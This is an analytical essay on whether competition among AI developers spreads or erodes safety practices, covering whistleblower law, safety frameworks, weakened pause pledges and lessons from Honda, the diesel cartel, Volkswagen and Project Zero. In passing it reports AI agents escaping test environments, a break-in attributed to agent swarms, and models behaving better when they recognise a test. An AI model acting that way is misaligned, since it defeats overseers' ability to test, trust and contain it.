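Many employees change companies for reasons unrelated to safety, and their moves spread capabilities. Finansavisen's *Tre ledende OpenAI-ingeniører har stukket til Meta* (2025, in Norwegian) reports that three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office left for Meta. Altman claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. In 2024 the head of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, joined Google DeepMind. When Coxon himself changed developers, he brought three years of experience in making models more capable. The ease of leaving for a rival thus disciplines employers but also speeds up the race between them, and a merger would stop both effects.

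When critics leave, a company also has fewer people to argue for caution. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists Schulman and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, among the departures of 2024, and reports that OpenAI changed the head of the team responsible for catastrophic risks twice in under a year. OpenAI says it gave the team's work to several other teams and put safety governance under a single committee, so the departures do not prove that the work stopped. But Hirschman's worry still applies, because the people most willing to object were also among those most able to get another job.

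### What American law protects

American law protects some of these employees, and only for some kinds of report.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | Would it cover a government project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers | Dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Probably not fully, because it excludes lawful federal activity |
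| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies | Securities fraud and breaches of financial rules | Only if a listed company ran it |
| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants | Lawbreaking, waste, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Its civil servants, for the most part |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors in the private sector | Lawbreaking, security lapses, and failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Probably the staff of companies working on it |

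Sayidali and colleagues, who describe SB 53's threshold, think it is too high. An employee who sees a model's monitoring fail may be unable to show that 50 people could be hurt. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the Sarbanes-Oxley protection. It will matter more as AI companies list their shares, since a false safety claim may also mislead investors. Employees of a project without shareholders would lose that protection.

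The federal bill would fill much of the gap. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require an employer who retaliated to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. No contract could waive these rights, so terms like OpenAI's in 2024 could not stop a former employee from warning Congress.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with power to act, but not to journalists, competitors or METR. Balesni says he discussed his proposal on model designs with a senior executive and a board member, so he might have had a claim under such a law if he could show that OpenAI fired him for doing so. The law would not have protected his and Korbak's conversations with outside researchers. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to cover public disclosure when other channels have failed or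 the danger is imminent. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, proposes adding reports that a company has broken its own safety rules.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in September he tried to pass the original by unanimous consent. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A House proposal would also replace California's SB 53 and the frontier safety laws of New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared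 Committee this Summer* (2026).

A civil servant in a government AGI project might have more legal protection than an OpenAI employee has now, because the 1989 law already covers reports of dangers that are not illegal. But secrecy would limit that protection. The law does not cover the public release of classified information, and it excludes the main intelligence agencies, where a project treated as a weapons programme might well be placed. The Grassley bill protects only lawful disclosures, so it would not help a contractor who revealed classified results either.

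In a government project, the officials who receive complaints would also be less independent. A worried OpenAI employee can write to the Attorney General, who has no stake in OpenAI's success. But the Attorney General and the managers of a government project would both answer to the president, which would leave Congress as the main place to take a complaint.

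## Whether one company's safety measures lead others to adopt or abandon them

Dario Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Developers have copied some of one another's precautions since 2023, but mostly ones that required little sacrifice at the time. They rarely copied precautions that meant losing a contract or accepting months of delay. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited less careful competitors as a reason to loosen their own rules.

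### How a precaution is supposed to spread

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways a careful company can improve the whole industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. Its public analyses of risk help society oversee AI.

Competition for researchers could lead one company to copy another's safety precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and attracts ten researchers, each worth $1 million a year to their employer. The first company to adopt it gains $8 million a year. A competitor losing those ten researchers would copy the precaution, because spending $2 million a year would keep staff worth $10 million. After that, neither company attracts extra recruits, but neither can drop the precaution without losing people.

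If the precaution costs $20 million, the first company takes a net loss of $10 million by adopting it, and the competitor has no reason to follow. Competition for staff should therefore spread precautions that are cheap or that recruits care about a great deal, but do little to spread one that delays a product by months.

Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but suspects that it exaggerates what candidates want, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may praise a practice that had little to do with her choice. His larger objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race to build powerful AI in order to influence how others build it. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that a leading company influences others more but also accelerates the field. Amodei also says that the method works to some extent for a company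 that isn't in the lead, which Zvi takes as a reason not to lead.

### What a careful company proves by surviving

Anthropic's commercial success is the obvious evidence that safety precautions don't have to ruin a company. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

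In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei called the years since he left OpenAI almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. It is a poor experiment because the two companies also differ in their products, customers and timing. Anthropic had also dropped its most demanding promise, to pause if its safeguards fell short, nine months before it sold shares. Its success therefore shows that a company can succeed commercially while publishing risk reports and running more safety tests, but not that it could do so while keeping that promise.

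Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Other developers did not follow its example, and a race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei believes the delay hurt Anthropic commercially, though nobody can know how well Claude would have sold if released earlier.

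### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Amodei's theory. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments to publish one each, and four more joined later. METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of those twenty companies had none that it recognised.

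Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. That is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but understates the delay for Google DeepMind, which took eight. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, seventeen months after Anthropic.

The twelve policies also differ in what they cover.

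| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
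| Tests designed not to understate what a model can do | 7 |

Three of the four most common elements in the policies METR counted let a company decide how much to do. Fewer companies adopted the elements that could stop a product or expose an alarming result. Protection against model theft is an exception, since it is expensive and eleven policies include it, but companies have their own reasons to prevent theft. METR counted what companies wrote down, so its count doesn't show which companies followed their policies.

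### Imitation or outside pressure

A company could have adopted a safety framework to copy Anthropic or in response to governments, and the timing of publication helps to tell which. Imitators would publish at scattered dates, as each began to lose recruits or customers, while companies under government pressure would publish close to a deadline. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published that month.

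Government pressure may explain part of OpenAI's quick response. The British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

The wording of the policies is better evidence of borrowing. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes nearly the same person, a novice with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's includes someone of medium skill with a scientific education. The Seoul promise did not require this level of detail. The companies probably read one another's policies or took advice from the same people, including METR.

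Safety frameworks probably spread in two stages. Anthropic showed that a company could publish one and a few competitors followed, then governments used those examples to ask other developers for frameworks too. If so, Anthropic's example mattered most through its effect on governments. Later legislation fits this account. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, which is easier for legislators to demand when a dozen companies already have one.

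Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a new safety framework has been weak evidence that the company is imitating its rivals, because the law may be the only reason it adopted one.

### How companies loosened their rules

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had included a similar option in a footnote to its October 2024 policy, so exceptions seem to spread between companies much as the frameworks themselves did.

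A fair argument for such a clause is that if a competitor's model will help anyone make a weapon, criminals will use that model, and OpenAI's stricter safeguards will annoy its customers without preventing much harm. This argument applies to misuse by customers but not to accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because a competitor's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape.

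The clause also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Suppose, with made-up figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 50% and still be more protective than the competitor. Another company with a similar clause could then use either of them as grounds for lowering its own safeguards.

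In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt or withhold models if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. According to Murgia, the company cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral promises. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June, Anthropic again argued that a pause by one company would be easier to carry out than a joint one but would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The company wanted several well-resourced developers to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it.

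This is a serious argument, but it would excuse any company from stopping first. It is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, in which one company acts alone and others follow. Anthropic might reply that easy precautions spread by example while burdensome ones need agreement, which would be consistent with the recruitment example.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for stalling meaningful regulation for years and argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law leaves each company free to decide when it would stop.

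In July 2026 the institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

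The four companies that retreated are the four at the top of the ranking. This must be partly because the other companies had made fewer promises to break. xAI's policy, for instance, had never set conditions for halting development. The four companies may have followed one another's lead, or they may have responded separately to the same pressure for speed, and the grades can't show which.

The index also shows a weakness in using competitors as benchmarks. Companies that measured themselves only against one another might aim no higher than Anthropic, which ranked first but received only a C+ from the reviewers. Some companies reject the standard itself. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models openly, and argued that such models are a check on the few companies that decide in private what is safe.

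### The Pentagon contract

In February 2026, Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration publicly cut ties with it. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Murgia writes that OpenAI claimed to have negotiated its safeguards independently and that Google followed suit.

The Pentagon still had access to advanced AI after Anthropic refused, because another company was ready to supply it. Anthropic may still have influenced the terms. The dispute drew attention to what OpenAI would allow, and OpenAI evidently felt it had to say it had safeguards. Without the text of both contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the limits OpenAI negotiated were weaker than the ones Anthropic wanted.

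Some customers rewarded the refusal. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. But the publicity would have helped the app whatever people thought of the dispute, and a few days of downloads do little to make up for losing the government's goodwill.

A single developer might have handled this better or worse, depending on who controlled it. A private monopoly's refusal could have had much more effect than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon would have had no other domestic supplier of comparable models. A government-owned project could hardly have refused, and the public might never have learned that anyone inside it objected.

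### The matching pledges of September 2026

In June 2026 the leading companies still disagreed about who should slow AI down. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was the pledge on embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made alone while calling on governments to require other companies to match it. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The third was for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

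Amodei's reasons for acting then were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that every developer should behave as if the break-in had happened to it.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support soon afterwards. Altman's pledge is the clearest case of a competitor copying a promise, because the promise was specific and OpenAI matched it quickly. But after the break-in, OpenAI needed to reassure people regardless of what Anthropic did. Neither Trump nor the Chinese government wanted the slowdown.

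Both companies then gave evaluators less than the pledge implied, partly because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect, as Zvi observes. Competition helped produce the pledge but also limited how fully the companies carried it out.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman write that the pause hurt the company's competitive position in a real way. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The pause is hard to attribute to Amodei's essay, because the summer's break-ins had given OpenAI urgent reasons of its own.

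### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had caused the postponement, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

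Six weeks is a real concession between companies that, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks brought roughly as much improvement as twelve weeks had at the old pace.

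The true delay is probably shorter. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller-scale research will continue and make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors were not worried, although other news may have moved the price.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches.

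The most novel measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to improve future models. This prevents the fastest form of self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor, and gives researchers time to study the model first. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese article, explains that the restriction does not apply to safety research once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary period.

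A few hours later OpenAI published two principles of its own. It said there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which can change over time, and that developers should have to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI gave no figures for the limits or the thresholds and named no one to enforce them. Unlike Anthropic, it did not announce a training delay or a waiting period.

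To measure capability across companies, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a body of text (lower is better). InfoQ reports that the perplexity of OpenAI's models, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Publishing these figures gave competitors useful information about OpenAI's progress. Companies could use perplexity to compare their models only if they all tested on the same text and none had trained on it.

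OpenAI had begun moving toward this position earlier, although the timing looks like a response to Amodei. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree not to pass a set level of capability until their methods of monitoring models reached a clear milestone. OpenAI now wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor a model, a concern that Balesni and Korbak had pressed inside the company before it dismissed them.

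OpenAI and Anthropic influenced each other. In a footnote, Amodei credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer of 2026, and his first proposed legal requirement would make every frontier developer do the same. On 18 November OpenAI had also described how it keeps models in training off the internet and can stop one within 35 seconds. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models in restricted computing clusters. The summer's break-ins may have prompted these similar measures more than either company's example did.

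Google DeepMind gave no sign of slowing. On 29 November it attributed a large gain in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Anthropic's waiting period is supposed to restrain.

### What each step cost and whether anyone copied it

| Step | Cost to the company that took it | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays the first Claude, 2022 | About six months, and perhaps an early lead | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
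| Anthropic publishes a safety framework, 2023 | Little until a model reached a threshold | Eleven others had one by December 2025, most of them after the Seoul promise |
| Anthropic refuses some military uses, February 2026 | Its relationship with the US government | OpenAI signed a deal within hours, and Google followed |
| Anthropic pledges to admit embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Staff time and the risk of bad publicity | OpenAI made the same pledge and then allowed less |
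| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | A real competitive cost, by its own account | Anthropic delayed training two months later, for its own stated reasons |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | At least six weeks, partly offset by other research | OpenAI proposed common limits but no delay |
| Anthropic adopts a waiting period, November 2026 | Two weeks without its newest model in capabilities research | OpenAI's principles included no equivalent |

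Competitors had only days to respond to the November measures before the period covered here ended, so the last two rows could change. The earlier rows mostly fit the prediction that precautions spread only if they require little sacrifice. Embedded evaluators are a partial exception, because a developer gives up some secrecy by accepting them and OpenAI still agreed to them, at a time when the whole industry was in trouble.

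If a country had only one AI project, no domestic rival could use a six-week delay to overtake it, as the racing model predicts competing companies would. The project would therefore not face the problem that stopped companies from copying one another's burdensome safety measures. But outsiders would also have no second company's pause to compare with the project's decisions.

### Turning one company's precautions into law

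OpenAI complained in its November statement that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei reached a similar conclusion and asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and a limit on the pace of progress. A company that already takes a precaution loses little when the law requires it of everyone, and its competitors can no longer gain an advantage by skipping it.

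Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments but suspects a legal requirement would be easy to evade. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its actual policy. A company less interested in safety could submit a document that technically complied with the law but gave regulators very little information.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, accuses Anthropic of using safety rules to burden smaller companies. InfoQ quotes him as saying that Anthropic's draft legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations, while leading models now use about 10^27. He says the draft would also count later training, so a start-up that adapted an openly available model might need audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei denies any intention to burden smaller companies and says the rules he supports fall entirely or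 disproportionately on frontier companies.

If Sacks has described the draft correctly, his objection to the threshold is a good one, and a revenue test like the $500 million one in SB 53 would address much of it. Without such a test, the fixed cost of compliance could drive out small developers and leave fewer companies with the skill to check the leaders.

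## What other industries show about competitors as watchdogs

Competition has improved safety most clearly when one company proved that a safer product was possible and a regulator could measure the result. Competitors have a weaker record of exposing each other's failures, and at least once they secretly agreed not to compete on cleaner products. In American nuclear power, companies that barely compete have watched each other closely since 1979.

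### An engine that Detroit said could not be built in time

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and other carmakers argued that these limits were impossible to meet, according to *The CVCC Engine*, Honda's own history of the episode.

In 1970 Honda, a motorcycle maker with a small car business, spent about $25 million on a cleaner engine. Toyota and Nissan, which were far larger, each spent about $22 million on all their pollution research. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), a study for the US Department of Transportation, explains that Honda's managers thought the company needed a significant innovation to survive against Toyota and Nissan.

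The conditions that burn off carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons also produce nitrogen oxides, a third pollutant. Honda's engine limited this with a small extra chamber around each spark plug. The carburettor fed a fuel-rich mixture into this chamber and a much leaner one into the main cylinder. The spark lit the rich mixture, which then lit the lean one. The lean mixture burned slowly, so the peak temperature stayed low enough to limit nitrogen oxides while the other two pollutants had time to burn. The engine did not need a catalytic converter, the exhaust-cleaning device that most other carmakers were working on.

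Honda announced the engine in February 1971, while it was still a research project, and unveiled it in October 1972. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked for cars and tested three of them from 7 to 14 December. Abernathy and Ronan report the results in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| High mileage | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.98 |
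| Limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Honda's hydrocarbon emissions were 37% below the limit and its carbon monoxide emissions 24% below, even at high mileage. Honda told the EPA it no longer wanted the one-year postponement that most other carmakers were seeking, according to Time's *Honda Comes Clean*.

Detroit's engineers replied that Honda's engine used 25% more fuel, lost 25% of its power and would not suit large American cars. Honda then fitted its system to two General Motors cars, the small Vega and the big Chevrolet Impala. Both met the 1975 limits and used less fuel than before, though the Impala's saving was slight. From 1974 to 1977 the EPA rated the Honda Civic with this engine the most economical of about 300 models it tested. Ford also doubted that the engine could meet the stricter limit on nitrogen oxides planned for 1976. This objection had more substance, because the National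 Academy of Sciences found that the engine cut nitrogen oxides by about 83%, short of the required 90%. The academy still expected it to qualify, at least in smaller sizes, and called it the most promising system for 1976.

### What the regulator did with Honda's results

In May 1972, William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, refused the carmakers' requests for a delay. A federal appeals court told him to reconsider, and he issued a new decision on 11 April 1973 (U.S. Senate, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). He accepted that every Honda the agency had tested easily met the limits. But he found that other carmakers would need well over five years to convert their factories to Honda's system, and he postponed the 1975 limits by a year.

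Ruckelshaus still set temporary limits for the period of the delay that cut emissions by about half from 1974 levels, and stricter ones for California that would force carmakers to fit catalytic converters there. He also compared the companies with one another. His staff estimated that at least 93% of General Motors' sales could meet the original limits, compared with 55% of Ford's and none of Chrysler's. In each of the previous three years, Chrysler had spent only between a sixth and a tenth as much as Ford or General Motors on controlling emissions. If Chrysler had been the only carmaker, the EPA would have had less reason to think its spending was low.

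Ruckelshaus also weighed his witnesses' motives, much as the economic models of opposed interests recommend. He wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings of production trouble because they wanted a delay. But he took seriously the similar warnings from two suppliers of catalyst parts, who gave them even though a delay would hurt their sales. Another supplier, Engelhard, had testified aggressively for the original deadline the year before, and its representative claimed that this had influenced Chrysler's decision to buy catalysts elsewhere. AI evaluators run a similar risk when they testify against developers they depend on for access or fees.

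Honda's example did more to show that the limits were achievable than to spread its engine. Toyota, Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu took licences, and General Motors' president revealed that GM had asked about buying 400,000 engines, which Honda lacked the capacity to make. American carmakers met the limits mainly with catalytic converters. Abernathy and Ronan note that Detroit had already invested heavily in them.

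Honda's challenge worked because Congress had set a numerical limit with a deadline, and the EPA could test any car against that limit in its own laboratory. AI has few equivalents. Testers can count how often an attack on a model succeeds, but no American law sets a maximum success rate, and SB 53 lets each developer write its own thresholds. A careful developer can show that its model is safer on a particular test, but its competitors can still say the test is the wrong one.

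If the inventor of a new AI training method published it, competitors could copy it much faster than Detroit could have copied Honda's engine, because they would need no new factories. Honda was a foreign company, so it would have embarrassed Detroit even if all the American carmakers had merged, and a Chinese developer might do the same to a single Western AI project. But Honda had to submit its cars to the EPA to sell them in the United States, whereas a developer shut out of the Western market would have no reason to let Western officials test its models.

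### When carmakers agreed not to do better than the law

Competitors can also agree that none of them will do what Honda did. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had illegally colluded over how well their diesel cars would clean their exhaust. The scheme ran for five years, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*.

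The agreement concerned the tank for AdBlue, a urea solution that diesel cars of this kind inject into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. According to the European Commission's account of the case, the companies coordinated their tank sizes and the distances between refills, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

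A car with a 16-litre AdBlue tank that uses 1.6 litres every 1,000 kilometres can go 10,000 kilometres between refills. If its maker doubled the consumption to clean the exhaust more thoroughly, the car would need a refill every 5,000 kilometres or a 32-litre tank. A larger tank takes up space and adds weight, which a carmaker would accept more readily if it feared that a competitor was about to advertise a cleaner car. DieselNet quotes the Commission's finding that the companies had removed this uncertainty about whether any of them would exceed the legal requirements.

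Buyers lost out when three carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaner emissions, even though the agreement did not require any of them to break the legal limits. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required but avoided competing on it. While the agreement held, neither BMW nor Daimler tried to outdo the other, so nobody could point to one company's cleaner diesels and ask why the other's were dirtier.

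The BMW Group disputes that the agreement had much effect on its own cars. It said that it had consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes, often fitting two, and that the Commission had recognised this in its decision. If so, the agreement did not tightly constrain every company, but it could still have reduced the pressure on the others, since each knew roughly what the rest planned.

Daimler, one of the participants, told the Commission about the cartel and paid nothing, though it would otherwise have owed about €727 million. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) gives the total fine as €875,189,000, of which Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW about €373 million. EU law offers full immunity to the first cartel member to report the cartel, so each member has to worry that another will report first. Even so, the authorities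 opened the case only in 2017, after the scheme had ended, and took four more years to decide it.

### Which agreements between AI developers would be similar

Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) lists joint work by the carmakers that the Commission did not object to, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck, quality standards for the liquid, and a shared software platform for dosing it. These helped the technology work without limiting how clean any car could be. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* concludes more generally that competitors may cooperate on environmental goals when this helps competition, but may not use such cooperation as cover for a cartel.

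The distinction applies to the standards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been drafting together. An agreement to run a common test for at least two weeks would set a minimum, and any company could still test for four. An agreement not to test for longer than two weeks, or an exchange of plans that showed each company that no other intended to, would be closer to what the carmakers did. A narrow exemption from competition law could protect common minimums and shared incident reports while leaving the second kind of arrangement illegal.

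Agreements to slow down are harder to classify. In the 2021 decision, the EU for the first time punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price-fixing or division of customers. Developers that agreed to delay more capable models would also be restricting technical development, though for safety. A regulator would have to judge the agreement's purpose and likely effect, so AI companies have good reason to seek permission in advance and publish what they agree.

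The legal ban on collusion applies to AI developers in both Europe and the United States, but it is less certain that anyone could detect a breach. Unlike the size of a tank, an understanding that nobody will publish a certain type of dangerous-capability result could not be measured, so rewards for the first company to confess would matter even more.

### Why no competitor caught Volkswagen

During the same years, Volkswagen was cheating on American emission tests. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. The Commission found no sign that the carmakers had coordinated on such software, so Reed Smith's account treats this as separate from the cartel.

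Researchers who did not sell cars discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted evidence that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, and commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test them. In 2013 the engineers drove two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their May 2014 report showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel engine could run cleanly on the road.

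California's air regulator and the EPA then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair, but the regulators' tests showed that emissions stayed high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

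Other carmakers were better equipped than a university to discover this. They routinely buy each other's cars and take them apart, and they had failed to match Volkswagen's apparent combination of low price, good fuel economy and clean exhaust. The study cost less than $100,000, a small sum for a car company. Yet no competitor publicly accused Volkswagen before the researchers did.

Nobody outside those companies knows whether they suspected anything. Some had reasons not to draw attention to diesel emissions on the road. Fiat Chrysler agreed in 2019 to pay about $800 million to settle American claims over software in its own diesels, and Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion, without admitting liability. A company with the same flaw gains little by exposing it, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's condition implies.

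The four AI developers whose models escaped from test environments in 2026 were in much the same position. The cheating software also resembles a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, although the model's developer may not have intended that behaviour.

Access and a regulator's power both mattered in catching Volkswagen. Anybody could rent a Jetta, so the researchers could test it on the road, where it exceeded emissions limits. Outsiders can likewise test a public AI model, but not agents that a developer runs internally. California could also refuse to let Volkswagen sell its new models, while the researchers alone could only have embarrassed the company. American regulators have no comparable power to block new AI models, although customers and courts can impose some of the same costs afterwards.

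### Google's deadline for other companies' flaws

Companies expose their competitors' failures most regularly in computer security. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team of researchers who look for flaws that attackers could exploit in widely used software, whoever makes it. Google competes with Apple and Microsoft, but its customers reach its services through Apple's phones and Microsoft's computers, so it has a commercial interest in finding those flaws.

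The team reports each flaw privately to the maker of the software and publishes it after 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. It made several adjustments to this rule:

- Makers that are about to issue a repair can have up to 14 extra days.
- The deadline falls to 7 days if criminals or spies are already using the flaw.
- If the maker repairs the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before it publishes the technical details, so that users can install the update.

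Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it has also announced which company's product is affected, without describing the flaw. The public then knows that the company's time to fix it has started.

*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) gives repair times for the flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported from 2019 to 2021. Of the 346 flaws they repaired, makers fixed about 85% within the 90-day deadline and only 18 after the allowed extension had also passed.

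| Maker | Flaws repaired | Share repaired within 90 days | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |

The average repair time across all makers fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. Deadlines probably contributed, though companies were also improving their update systems for other reasons. Comparing makers also makes it harder for Microsoft to defend 83 days as the time that careful repairs take, since the maintainers of Linux, a free operating system, need 25.

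### How the competitors objected

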